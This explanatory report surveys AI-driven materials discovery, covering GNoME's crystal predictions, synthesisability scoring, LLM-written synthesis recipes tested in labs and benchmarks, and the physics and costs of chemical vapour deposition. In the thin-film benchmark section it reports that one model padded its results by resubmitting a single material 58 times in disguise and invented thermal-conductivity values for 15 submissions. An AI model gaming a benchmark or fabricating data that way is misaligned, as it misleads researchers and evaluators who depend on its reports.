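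All ten random entries matched a structure type already in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. The sample is small, and even if a quarter of the list had new structure types, ten random entries would miss them all about one time in eighteen. The symmetry statistics are stronger evidence because they cover all 384,870 entries. Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that "we have yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", though they expected the list to contain some and thought its overall compositions were credible. One of the ten, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, extends a well-known family of alloys, and they called it impressive that the method could find new members.

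The DeepMind team's main evidence that its predictions are realistic, which predates this criticism, is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals (Google DeepMind, 2023). Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the team, made the same point when Berkeley Lab (2023) announced the results. Those laboratories were not working from GNoME's list, so the matches show that GNoME finds crystals that chemists can make. They do not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the entries that chemists tried and failed to make. A later comparison, *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), found 17 recent syntheses in the ICSD among 554,054 GNoME structures on or very near the hull. Because it covers only recent work, it neither updates nor contradicts the figure of 736.

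Researchers disagree partly over what counts as a discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri call GNoME's output a list of proposed compounds, since nobody has shown that any of them is useful. Basita Das told Dairaghi that a discovery requires making and validating the material. Joseph Montoya's team at the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning to screen three-element oxides, at a cost of about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified. The team then removed compounds with rare or toxic elements, chose six targets for the laboratory, and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Ben Savitzky, a physicist who worked on the project, expected the next round to go faster.

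### Scoring what chemists could make

Several groups have trained models to estimate a material's synthesisability directly from its formula or structure, meaning whether a chemist can make it by some practical route. Training such a model on both successful and failed syntheses is difficult because records of failures hardly exist, and a compound missing from the literature may be impossible to make or merely untried.

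The usual solution is positive-unlabelled learning. A program takes a random subset of hypothetical compounds, treats them as failures, and trains a classifier to tell them from known compounds. The classifier scores the hypothetical compounds left out. After many rounds with different subsets, the program combines the scores and labels every hypothetical compound as makeable or not. A neural network learns from these labels. In effect, a compound gets a high score if it resembles those that chemists have already made.

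Developers usually report the share of known compounds that a model classifies as makeable, typically 80–90%. This measure doesn't detect overconfidence, since a model that approved every compound would score 100%. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore ran four models on their 2,673 generated oxides and compared the predictions with the calculated energies.

| Model | What it uses | Oxides rated makeable | Of the 679 oxides more than 200 meV/atom above the hull |
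|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Formula | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | Structure | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | Structure | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | Formula | 14% | Falls towards zero |

Only 16% of the oxides were plausible targets according to the thermodynamic tests. Three of the four models in the table approved far more than that, including many crystals so unstable that making one would be exceptional. A fifth model approved 98%. The first four all agreed on only 14% of the oxides, approving half of those and rejecting the other half.

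SynthNN came closest. Its developers trained it against many invented formulas, while the others used hypothetical compounds from databases, which tend to resemble real ones. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that the wider variety taught it to reject more. It may reject too much, since it approved only a quarter of the 136 oxides on the hull. The comparison is also limited because a model that had learned something about reaction speeds would score worse for departing from the calculated energies. They acknowledge that only synthesis attempts can settle the matter, but judge that the current models are probably no more useful than calculated energies.

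Some evidence comes from the laboratory. The model in *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gave scores of 0.96 and 0.75 to two compounds, Y₆FeSi₂S₁₄ and BaYb₂F₈, that other groups later made. These two successes are weak evidence without the number of high-scoring compounds that chemists could not make. Prein and colleagues ran a better test because they chose their 16 targets by score in advance. They made seven of them by powder synthesis. Measuring how much the score helped would also require the success rate for low-scoring compounds treated the same way. The failures of Di Gianluca and colleagues are not a fair comparison because they used a different method on different compounds.

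### How many deserve an attempt

A rough estimate for GNoME's list starts with its 384,870 entries. Removing the compounds of scarce or highly radioactive elements that Cheetham and Seshadri counted leaves about 343,000. If 80–84% of these are really disordered, 55,000 to 69,000 are left. If two in five of those have a selective recipe, as with the generated oxides, 22,000 to 28,000 remain, which would take one A-Lab about 20 years.

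This estimate is more likely too high than too low. The two-in-five figure comes from three-element oxides, and compounds of four or five elements usually have more competitors. The estimate also counts compounds whether or not they are useful. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that even the few GNoME crystals with a suggested use, as solid electrolytes, have a basic weakness, because large, soft ions such as telluride and iodide let lithium move easily but break down at battery voltages. However, some of the excluded compounds may be worth trying to make, because disordered materials can be useful too.

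Prein and colleagues produced a far shorter list by applying their score to crystals from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria that nobody had yet made. They found several hundred highly synthesisable candidates, which one A-Lab could try in less than a year. The backlog therefore represents anywhere from a few months' to three centuries' work, depending on the ranking.

A poor ranking therefore has much the same effect as a shortage of good candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 380,000 candidates are both makeable and useful. A laboratory that picked 1,245 a year at random would find about three of them. Ten such laboratories would find about 33, as would one laboratory with a ranking that made each pick ten times as likely to be good. The databases have long been large enough. Cavignac and colleagues report that 99% of the structures their current pipeline sends to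 DFT lie within 100 meV/atom of the hull, compared with around 0.1% in early searches, so that threshold no longer helps laboratories choose among them.

Ranking a list of candidates only helps if the list includes a suitable material. If no entry both conducts lithium well and withstands battery voltages, researchers have to generate new candidates with those properties as the goal, as MatterGen does for stiffness. In such cases there is a real shortage of candidates, no matter how many stable crystals the databases hold.

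Much of the sorting that Cheetham and Seshadri did by hand relies on textbook knowledge and a searchable database. They recognised, for example, that a predicted arsenate, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, is an analogue of a known phosphate, and that a compound with both zirconium and hafnium probably has the two elements mixed. They considered this impractical to do by hand for almost 400,000 entries. An LLM agent with access to the ICSD could attempt to sort them all, and Pires and colleagues' agent made a similar judgement about SrSnS₂. Such checks could remove many of the trivial and impossible entries, but a chemist would still need a recipe for each of the rest.

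## Finding a recipe: can language models say how to make a material?

A recipe for an oxide powder can be as short as two raw materials, a temperature and a time. Lambard's *Beyond Structure* (2026) defines a complete recipe as one that also gives the proportions, the order of operations, the atmosphere and the pressure. Six such settings with five possible values each give 15,625 recipes for a single material. Prein and colleagues made and analysed 24 samples in three days, and at that pace trying every recipe would take more than five years. Chemists instead start from what worked for similar compounds. LLMs learn from far more published recipes than any chemist can read, so they might suggest better starting points.

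### Why recipes are hard to predict

DFT can estimate whether a compound is stable. But *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (2026) reports that solid-state synthesis lacks robust simulation models and that planning has come to rely on data from earlier syntheses.

Raw materials rarely turn into the target in one step. Grains react where they touch, and the first compound to form is often an unwanted one, like the Ba₂TiO₄ that appears on the way to barium titanate. Each reaction releases part of the energy available at the start. If an early product is very stable, too little energy may remain to drive the last step, and longer heating then helps little. Lambard lists such kinetic traps among the main reasons predicted materials fail in the laboratory. Which compounds form along the way depends on the raw materials and how the furnace heats them, and the vessel can also affect the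 result, so two recipes with the same composition and final temperature can give different powders.

Chemists can usually make a material in several ways, and a single recipe can give a mixture of products. Testing LLMs on recipes is therefore complicated, because there is no single right answer as there is for a melting point. One earlier benchmark counted an LLM's choice of raw materials as correct only if it matched the one recipe on record, so it marked other workable choices wrong. The score could also have been too high, because the LLM may have seen the published recipe during training.

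Published recipes are few by the standards of machine learning, often omit details, and mostly describe successes, so they are a poor sample of what chemists have tried. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science differs from image and language generation because data are scarce and synthesis is complex, and that AI can produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

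Lambard reports that large computational surveys have rated more than 50,000 compounds as low in energy, and that chemists have made fewer than 2% of them. Chemists never tried to make most of the others, so this figure is not a failure rate. Lambard also separates two tasks that researchers often treat as one. Adjusting the temperature and time for a material that chemists already know how to make is a search over a few numbers. Designing the whole procedure for a new material is much harder, and for inorganic solids the methods are still at an early stage.

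### The Johns Hopkins trial

A group at Johns Hopkins University tested LLMs on both tasks in the laboratory. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compares a chemist's recipes with an LLM's for the same 21 oxides, 12 of them known and nine unreported. All 21 belong to the Ruddlesden–Popper family, Aₙ₊₁BₙO₃ₙ₊₁, which the group picked because it has many known members and probably some undiscovered ones. In these crystals, slabs of perovskite (a network of metal–oxygen octahedra joined at their corners) alternate with layers arranged like rock salt, and *n* is the number of octahedral layers in each slab.

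Gregory Bassen, the lead author, wrote all the human recipes and asked the LLM for the others. Members of the group carried out each recipe twice, working only from the written text, and used XRD to see what had formed. If both Bassen's recipe and the LLM's failed, the LLM received the results, and he and the LLM each wrote a new recipe for a second round. The paper's main text does not name the LLM that wrote the recipes. GPT-5.2 appears only in a later comparison of the temperatures that several LLMs suggested.

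For BaCeO₃, for example, the chemist's and the LLM's recipes both started from barium carbonate and cerium oxide. The chemist heated the mixture in oxygen, first to 900 °C and then, if necessary, to 1,000 °C. The LLM's recipe used air, with a second heating at 1,200–1,400 °C. It was also more detailed and often gave alternatives, such as grinding by hand or in a ball mill, while the chemist's did not mention a grinding method or a type of crucible. Both recipes produced pure BaCeO₃, which forms so readily that a wide range of conditions will work.

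| Targets | Recipes by | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 known compounds | Chemist | 20 of 24 (83%) | 2 of 4 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| 12 known compounds | LLM | 18 of 24 (75%) | 2 of 4 | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| 9 unreported compounds | Chemist | 3 of 18 (17%) | 5 of 18 | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| 9 unreported compounds | LLM | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 18 | 5 of 36 (14%) |

Bassen and colleagues publish the percentages, and the counts follow from those and the list of targets. The paper presents the last column as the results of round two, but the figures must combine both rounds, because only two known compounds went into round two and their four trials cannot give a success rate of 79%.

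Among the known compounds, the chemist outperformed the LLM only on LaNiO₃. Its nickel atoms need a higher charge than usual, which takes more oxygen than ordinary furnace heating provides. The chemist used a molten-salt method that the group had only recently developed, and the LLM may never have encountered it. For La₄Ni₃O₁₀, the chemist's and the LLM's first recipes both used too little heat and oxygen pressure, but their second recipes worked. Neither made Sm₂CoO₄, which chemists have reported making only with a laser-heated technique.

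A known compound counted as a success if XRD detected it at all, even when most of the sample was something else, as happened with La₃Ni₂O₇ for both recipes. These percentages would be lower if the test had required a pure sample, as measuring properties usually does.

For an unreported target, success meant evidence of any new compound, intended or not. In the first round, all the successes came from two of the nine targets, Ba₂TbO₄ and Ba₂CeO₄, and both the chemist and the LLM had some success with each. The choice of target therefore mattered more than who wrote the recipe. The successful samples gave XRD peaks that matched no known compound. Bassen and colleagues worked out the size and shape of the repeating cells but did not solve the structures, which they left as a challenge for others to predict.

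In the second round, the chemist's recipes gave evidence of a new compound in five of 18 trials and the LLM's in one. The chemist may have learned more from the first results, but a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if the recipes were equally good. One round of feedback is also a weak test of how well LLMs can guide a longer series of experiments.

The group solved only one new structure from its attempts at unreported oxides, and it did so by accident. The unidentified peaks from Ba₂TbO₄ prompted the chemist to try growing single crystals, whose structure is easier to determine than a powder's. The recipe combined barium carbonate, potassium carbonate and terbium oxide in a platinum crucible, but the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead of with the terbium oxide. This formed crystals of Ba₃PtO₅, in which the octahedra link into chains, a type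 of structure nobody had reported before. Later, someone left the crucible in hydrochloric acid after a routine cleaning, and crystals of a barium platinum chloride grew as the acid evaporated. Bassen and colleagues attribute the discovery of Ba₃PtO₅ to collaboration between human and LLM, but the recipe was the chemist's. The LLM contributed at most through its first-round samples, which showed the same unidentified peaks.

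Repeat trials did not always give the same result. Both of the chemist's first-round trials for Ba₂CeO₄ followed the same written instructions, yet only one produced the new compound. Bassen and colleagues suggest that small differences in furnace temperature, humidity or raw materials were the cause. In the second round, the LLM's recipe for the same target offered two methods. The trial using dry powders succeeded, and the one using a molten salt failed.

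The paper concludes that humans and LLMs perform similarly. This fits the data but is a weak claim, because the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. It also included only one chemist, and all the targets came from one family. Even so, an LLM that matched a specialist on most known compounds from a one-line request would be useful to a laboratory without such a specialist. Where an expert already writes the recipes, it would save some writing time but would not change the share of attempts that succeed, which is the second factor in the formula for output.

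Experts do not find new oxides easily either. The Toyota team that found the calcium–ruthenium oxide used XRD to monitor its reactions as it heated the samples, but only one of the six chemical systems it studied gave new compounds, according to *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide highlights capability gaps*. Chemists had considered all six systems well explored.

### Recipes for unfamiliar thin films

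LLMs did far worse on *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark that Discovered Materials, a San Francisco startup, published in August 2026. Chip designers would like to stack memory directly on top of processors, which would save much of the energy used to move data, but the insulating layers between them trap heat. In the benchmark, LLMs have to find better insulators, also called dielectrics. Calculations must show that a candidate conducts heat at more than 20 watts per metre-kelvin, has a dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field) below 10, is reasonably stiff and is dynamically stable.

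Seven frontier models found more than 500 such materials. According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026), the benchmark counted a material as new if it found no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions, so some of the compositions may already be known.

The LLMs also had to write a recipe for growing each material as a thin film. Specialists in film growth wrote the marking criteria, and another LLM applied them. The specialists reviewed and calibrated its grading. The company lists the verdicts for four models:

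| Model | Reviewer would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna produced no plausible recipe either. The most common fault was the lack of a reasonable way to form the intended compound, and some recipes would have been dangerous to try. The list of discoveries also needs some caution. In an early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times, disguised as larger repeating cells. In another run, it invented thermal conductivities for 15 consecutive submissions.

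These verdicts are predictions that no laboratory result yet supports or contradicts. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, but had reported no success by 20 October 2026, according to EconoTimes. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* tests an LLM's judgement of recipes against experiments. The researchers tried to make eight oxides under 30 sets of conditions each, 240 syntheses in all. They then had an LLM compare the recipes in pairs and rank them, and checked its rankings against the results. Nobody has done the same for the insulator recipes.

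The August leaderboard does not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the closest evidence on them comes from organic chemistry. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Three Claude models, including pre-release versions of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, planned routes to four complex molecules that university laboratories had made or nearly made but not yet published. Each model had one attempt per molecule and no access to the literature. Three professors reviewed the 12 plans, most of which had more than 25 steps, without knowing which model had written which. Two of the professors put the plans at about the level of a first- or early-year graduate student. Some steps matched chemistry that the professors' own groups had used or investigated.

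Those results may not carry over to solids. Organic chemists build a molecule through a series of known reactions that each change particular bonds, and the software for planning these reactions is mature. Lambard thinks this software applies only partly to inorganic solids, where the outcome depends on competing compounds and on how fast atoms can move.

### Why the two results differ

At Johns Hopkins, three in four LLM trials succeeded for known oxides, while about one in 500 of the thin-film recipes was plausible. Most of that gap comes from the difference in target materials. Almost every member of the Ruddlesden–Popper family has a close relative that chemists have already made by mixing carbonates or oxides and heating them, so an LLM that suggests this standard method with reasonable temperatures will often succeed. For Ba₂TbO₄, every LLM that Bassen and colleagues compared chose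 a maximum temperature within 100 °C of the chemist's. The unidentified compound appeared in samples heated to between 1,125 and 1,360 °C, so the researchers think any of these LLMs would probably have found it.

A thin film requires more decisions, including the deposition method, the equipment, the source chemicals for each element and the conditions on the surface. The sources must also react with each other before they escape or form something else. Film growth alone probably doesn't explain the difficulty. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 3.7 out of 5 for recipes in atomic layer deposition, a way of growing films one layer at a time. The two benchmarks use different scales and questions, but the older result suggests that LLMs do better when they can draw on established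 processes.

The candidates also differed. Bassen and colleagues chose unreported compounds whose relatives made their existence likely. The LLMs in the benchmark chose their own candidates, mainly for their properties. The published criteria require dynamic stability but set no limit on energy above the hull, so some candidates may lie far above it. A recipe may therefore have been judged bad because no recipe could make the material. The benchmark has no recipes from human experts for the same candidates, so it cannot separate bad recipes from impossible materials. At Johns Hopkins, the chemist succeeded in only 17% of first-round trials for unreported compounds, even though the family was chosen to be favourable and success was defined generously.

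The standards of proof also differ. Johns Hopkins counted even a trace of the target in an XRD pattern as a success, while a thin-film recipe had to convince a grader before anyone tried it, and graders can reject recipes that would have worked. Discovered Materials says a film-growth experiment often costs hundreds of dollars. At an assumed $300 each, trying every recipe once would cost about $150,000. Many companies could afford that, but a single failed attempt would reveal little about a material, since the first recipe seldom works even for experts.

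### Models trained on recipes

Before general LLMs became good at chemistry, researchers trained smaller ones on recipes. In the MIT-led project *Large Language Model-Guided Prediction Toward Quantum Materials Synthesis*, Okabe, West and colleagues (2024) further trained an openly available GPT model on reactions that software had extracted from papers. One version predicted the products from the raw materials, another the raw materials from the products, and a third wrote the whole chemical equation for a given target.

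According to the paper's summary, accuracy rose from under 40% to under 80% with this training, and then to around 90%. The last increase came from a change in how the team measured accuracy. The first measure looked for matching terms in the predicted and correct equations. The new one compares the number of atoms of each element in every formula, so it treats BaTiO₃ and TiBaO₃ as the same compound. This correction is sensible, but the new measure also gives high scores to wrong answers. In one example, the model predicted Bi₃La₃Ti₃FeO₁₅ instead of Bi₂La₃Ti₃FeO₁₅ and scored 0.996 out of 1, even though the extra bismuth makes it a different compound and the equation no longer balances. On the hardest task, writing the full equation from the target alone, the model scored 0.70 on the old measure and 0.84 on the new one. Even a correct equation would not include the temperature, time and atmosphere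 needed to make the material.

Later systems supply an LLM with relevant information instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model* (2026) describes software that looks up published syntheses of materials with similar chemistry, structure and energies. An LLM then proposes routes, raw materials and conditions, and scores each route on energy, reaction speed and how accessible it is. The system chose the correct synthesis method 91.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the LLM alone, and this result held up on materials reported after the database's cutoff date. Choosing the method is only the first decision in a recipe, so these figures don't measure how often a complete recipe would work.

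Researchers can also test LLM recipes in a simplified simulation. *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials* (Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2026) combines a database of energies with a rough model of reaction speeds for the oxides of niobium, a well-studied system. In the simulation, LLM routes were more viable than those from standard path-planning algorithms, which search for a route step by step. Staley and colleagues describe these algorithms as a foil, not as serious competitors. Several members of the team also worked on the Johns Hopkins trial, and laboratory results like that trial's could show how far to trust such a simulation.

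The recipe model with the best laboratory evidence is *DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which is a diffusion model, not an LLM. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere built it for zeolites, porous crystals that industry uses as catalysts and to absorb or exchange chemicals. Zeolites crystallise from a wet gel over days or weeks, often around an organic molecule that acts as a template for the pores. The researchers trained the model on 23,961 recipes from 50 years of papers. It works much like MatterGen, but training adds noise to the numbers in a recipe instead of to the positions of atoms. A chemist enters the zeolite structure and the template, and the model generates a range of values for the ingredients, the crystallisation temperature and the time.

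The range is important because one zeolite can have several different recipes. Suppose a zeolite forms in one day at 180 °C or in nine days at 120 °C. A conventional model trained to minimise its average error might suggest five days at 150 °C, which may not work. DiffSyn can suggest both recipes. On combinations of zeolite and template held back from training, its recipes were over 25% closer to the published ones than the next best model's, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. It also mapped the boundary between the conditions that produce FAU and those that produce LTA, a competing zeolite. MIT's *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* says DiffSyn can produce 1,000 recipes in under a minute.

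Pan and colleagues tested the model on UFI, a known zeolite, with a template that no published UFI recipe had used. They made UFI four times, and XRD confirmed the structure. The crystals had 19 silicon atoms for each aluminium atom, the highest ratio recorded for UFI, which should help the material withstand heat. Its thin, overlapping crystals are also promising for catalysis.

The chemists made some important choices themselves. Most of the generated recipes called for 100–150 °C, but the team chose 175 °C, which appeared in a minority. Higher temperatures speed up crystallisation and, above 170 °C, avoid the unwanted zeolite LTA. The team had already selected the template by a separate method, and it added seed crystals of UFI, a step DiffSyn does not cover. The team did not compare DiffSyn's recipes with those from a chemist or another model, and Pan and colleagues say a full test would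 also have to show that very different recipes fail. The result shows that experts can use the model's suggestions to reach a working recipe, but not how many experiments the suggestions save.

The training data averages about 100 recipes for each of its 233 zeolite structures, while an unreported compound has none. Elton Pan, who led the work, told MIT that the method should extend to other materials and that the bottleneck is now finding high-quality data for them.

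### The missing failures

Kristin Persson's example of a researcher who publishes only the sixteenth attempt applies to all of these models. If every published recipe for a compound uses 900–1,000 °C, a model cannot tell whether 800 °C fails or nobody tried it. It can imitate the successful recipes but has little basis for predicting which conditions will fail. AlphaGalileo's *From “dark data” to smart labs* (2026) describes a review of materials databases by researchers in China and Japan, who warn that models trained on successes generalise poorly and make overoptimistic predictions.

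Chemists' habits also distort the record of successful syntheses. DiffSyn predicted crystallisation times poorly, and Pan and colleagues suspect this is because chemists tend to test and report round numbers. Published times therefore cluster at certain values for reasons unrelated to chemistry.

Chemists do not write down everything they know. The cleaning step that led to the barium platinum chloride was so routine that the recipe did not include it. LLMs cannot recover such unrecorded details by reading the literature, but they can help collect what chemists did write down. *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (Shaffer, 2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis are converting instructions scattered through journals, textbooks and footnotes into a form that models can use.

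Several groups have started to record failures on purpose. By the counts above, 73 of the 128 syntheses in the Johns Hopkins trial failed, and Bassen and colleagues plan to release all the data. The 240 syntheses in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* cover the same 30 sets of conditions for every target, so they show both where a recipe works and where it stops working. Physics World's *New project takes aim at theory experiment gap in materials data* (2026) reports that the developers of a database linking calculated and measured data plan to add recipes and failed experiments.

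Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A success proves that a material can be made, but a failure may be due to the recipe, the equipment or a humid day, as the two trials of Ba₂CeO₄ suggest. Lambard similarly argues that whether a material is labelled impossible to make depends on the date, the equipment and how hard people have tried. A useful record of a failure therefore needs the full conditions and preferably a repeat trial.

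Such records take laboratory time to produce. The 240-synthesis benchmark needed 30 experiments for each compound. At that rate, the 22,000 to 28,000 GNoME candidates that pass the rough filters would require 660,000 to 840,000 syntheses, or well over 200 years of work at the pace of Prein and colleagues. Models will therefore have to learn from failures in a few families of materials and apply the lessons to others. The tests so far give little evidence of how well they can do that.

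## Chemical vapour deposition: what limits growth in a reactor

The LLMs' recipes did worst for thin films, which are also slow to test because each attempt takes a run in a specialised machine. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) grows films, crystals and nanotubes from reacting gases. Chipmakers use it to deposit insulating layers and silicon, toolmakers use it to coat cutting edges, and researchers use it to make graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms.

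### One run

A CVD reactor is a chamber or tube with a heater, gas lines and an exhaust. A controller on each line sets the gas flow rate. In a typical low-pressure run, an operator seals the substrate (the piece of material that the film will cover) in the chamber, pumps out the air and heats the substrate while an inert gas flows past. Once the substrate is hot enough, valves let in the precursors, gases that contain the film's elements. Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, is a common precursor for silicon.

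*Chemical Vapor Deposition Physics*, by the equipment maker MKS, describes what happens next. Precursor molecules travel to the surface, stick to it and break apart. The remaining atoms move across the surface until they reach a flaw or the edge of an unfinished layer. Other atoms join them there, forming islands that spread until they merge into a film. Leftover fragments, such as hydrogen, have to leave the surface because they block the sites where fresh precursor would land. When the film is thick enough, the operator shuts off the precursors, lets the reactor cool and takes out the sample.

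Growth may take up only a small part of a run. *Transforming the Synthesis of Carbon Nanotubes with Machine Learning Models and Automation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small robotic reactor at Peking University that takes 15 minutes to reach 800–1,000 °C. Hydrogen then prepares the metal catalyst and nanotubes grow on it, with each stage lasting from one second to about 17 minutes. Water cooling to 150 °C takes another seven minutes. Heating and cooling therefore take 22 minutes of a run that lasts 22 to 55 minutes, plus loading. The sapphire pieces that carry the catalyst also have to bake for five hours beforehand, but one round of catalyst loading covers about 800 of them.

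Most of the gases commonly used in chemical vapour deposition are toxic, according to the Simon Fraser University lecture notes *Chemical Vapour Deposition*. Laboratories keep the cylinders in cabinets that vent outdoors and send the gas through double-walled steel pipes. Commercial plants and large research sites also install leak detectors. A new material may therefore require a new gas line and a new safety review before the first run.

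### The two limits on growth

Gas slows down close to a solid surface and leaves a sluggish region there, the boundary layer, which precursor molecules have to cross by diffusion. The number that cross a unit of area each second is

**j = h (N − N₀), where h = D/δ**

Here N is the concentration of precursor in the main gas stream, N₀ the concentration at the surface, D the diffusion coefficient and δ the thickness of the boundary layer. The surface uses up the molecules at the rate

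**j = kₛN₀, where kₛ = A exp(−E/kT)**

The expression for kₛ is the Arrhenius formula. E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome to react, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and A is a constant for the reaction. In steady growth the two flows are equal, which eliminates N₀ and gives

**growth rate = (N/γ) × h kₛ / (h + kₛ)**

where γ is the number of atoms in a unit volume of film.

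The smaller of h and kₛ controls the growth rate. Suppose h is 10 and kₛ is 1 in the same units, so the last factor is 10/11, or 0.91. Doubling kₛ raises it to 1.67, but doubling h raises it only to 0.95. The surface reaction is the bottleneck here, so a better gas supply would barely increase growth.

At low temperatures the surface reaction is usually the slower step, and it speeds up sharply with temperature. With an assumed activation energy of 1.5 eV, raising the temperature from 627 to 637 °C makes the film grow about 24% faster. At high temperatures the reaction can consume gas faster than it reaches the surface, so diffusion limits growth. The diffusion coefficient rises only as about the 3/2 power of temperature, so the same ten-degree increase adds less than 2%. Gas flow matters much more in this regime.

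Growth rates vary widely even for a single material. *Progress in Polycrystalline SiC Growth by Low Pressure Chemical Vapor Deposition* gives rates from 0.1 to 100–200 micrometres an hour for silicon carbide grown from gases that contain chlorine. A film 0.1 micrometres thick would take an hour at the lowest rate and under four seconds at 100 micrometres an hour.

Manufacturers often prefer the surface reaction to limit the growth rate, according to NPTEL's *Fabrication of CMOS Integrated Circuits*, an Indian online course, because it is easier to hold many wafers at nearly the same temperature than to give each one the same supply of gas. When gas transport sets the rate and gas flows along a row of wafers, those upstream get a thicker film, and engineers sometimes tilt the plate holding the wafers to compensate. Pressure also affects which step limits growth. At atmospheric pressure (760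 torr), transport through the boundary layer sets the rate. At 0.1–10 torr, the surface reaction mostly sets it, but MKS notes that many of these low-pressure processes end up in a mixed regime.

### Why recipes seldom transfer

A written recipe gives the heater's temperature, the pressure and the gas flows, but the film depends on the temperature and gas concentration at its surface, which vary with the reactor. NPTEL lists gas velocity, temperature distribution and reactor shape among the factors that control the gas supply. If a chemist moves a recipe from a tube 2.5 cm wide to one 5 cm wide and keeps the same flow, the gas travels at a quarter of the speed. The boundary layer gets thicker, and the precursor has more time to react before it reaches the film. In a hot-wall reactor, some of the precursor also coats the tube.

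*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Data Scarcity in Machine Learning* (Biswajeet and Kadkhodaei, 2025) compiles graphene growth conditions from earlier papers. Two of the recipes produced a single layer on copper. One used 975 °C and about an eighth of atmospheric pressure for 90 seconds, and the other used 1,080 °C and full atmospheric pressure for five minutes. Each worked in its own reactor, but a third laboratory can learn little from them about what its own furnace will do.

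A simulation can account for a reactor's shape, and LLMs can help write one, though not yet reliably. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) examines LLM-assisted simulations of graphene growth on copper. The reactor's temperature varies by 970 °C along its length, so the gas is about four times as dense in the coldest part as in the hottest. Growth also slows as graphene covers the copper. The two main kinds of failure both came from this physics. The term that slows growth is easy to omit, and a simulation without it would still run, so someone has to check the output against real films.

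### CVD and its relatives

| Method | How the material reaches the surface | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal CVD | Gases react on a hot surface | Coats many pieces at once, including uneven ones | Needs suitable gases and often high heat |
| Metal-organic CVD | As above, with vapours of metal–carbon compounds | Semiconductor stacks with sharp boundaries | Many sources to keep steady |
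| Atomic layer deposition | Two gases take turns, each reacting until it has covered the surface | Control of thickness to less than a nanometre | Slow growth |
| Sputtering | Ions knock atoms off a solid target | Needs no volatile compounds | Less even in deep, narrow features |
| Molecular beam epitaxy | Beams of atoms land on a crystal in a very good vacuum | Very pure crystals, easy to monitor as they grow | Slow, with demanding vacuum equipment |

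Metal-organic CVD is the usual way to make the light-emitting layers in LEDs. According to *Epitaxial Growth of Ga2O3*, a review of gallium oxide films, each metal source sits in its own container with its own temperature and gas flow, and fast valves switch between the sources to build up layers.

CVD works only for elements that have a suitable volatile compound, or precursor. Gases and many liquids flow steadily through standard controllers, but MKS reports that most methods of delivering less volatile precursors have difficulty producing a repeatable flow. A predicted compound of four metals might need four such precursors, all flowing steadily at once and reacting in the same temperature range. Sputtering avoids this difficulty, which is partly why most of the recent autonomous thin-film systems described below use it.

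### How many materials a reactor can develop

Suppose a laboratory makes two runs each working day in its reactor, or 500 a year. A simple process has about five important settings, such as temperature, pressure, time and the flows of two gases. Trying every combination of five levels for each setting would take 3,125 runs, or just over six years. Chemists instead start from conditions that worked for similar films and change them according to the results. If each new material takes 100 runs, the laboratory can develop five a year, or about 17 if each takes 30.

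The cost of a run can be estimated with invented figures: a reactor that costs $500,000 and lasts ten years, a technician who costs $100,000 a year, and another $50,000 a year for gases, repairs and safety equipment. The total is $200,000 a year, or $400 a run at 500 runs a year, which is in the range of hundreds of dollars that Discovered Materials gave for a film-growth experiment. A simple tube furnace costs much less, and a production machine for large wafers costs much more. Halving the price of the reactor would make each run 12.5% cheaper, but reducing the number of runs per material from 100 to 30 would cut the cost per material by 70%, from $40,000 to $12,000.

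Reactor hours are also not interchangeable. Any impurity in the chamber can end up in the film, so a laboratory that grows semiconductors cannot freely lend its reactor to a project on copper or sodium compounds. Adding up the hours of reactors set up for different chemistries can therefore overstate how much work they can do.

### ARES and Carbon Copilot

The US Air Force Research Laboratory automated CVD early with ARES, a system that grew carbon nanotubes. A laser heated tiny catalyst-coated silicon pillars one at a time, and ARES tracked growth from the light scattered back. Each pillar acted as a separate small reactor that heated and cooled almost instantly. Software then chose the conditions for the next pillar. When the team published its results in 2016, Wright-Patterson AFB's *Disrupting the research process* gave the aim as making research 100 times faster.

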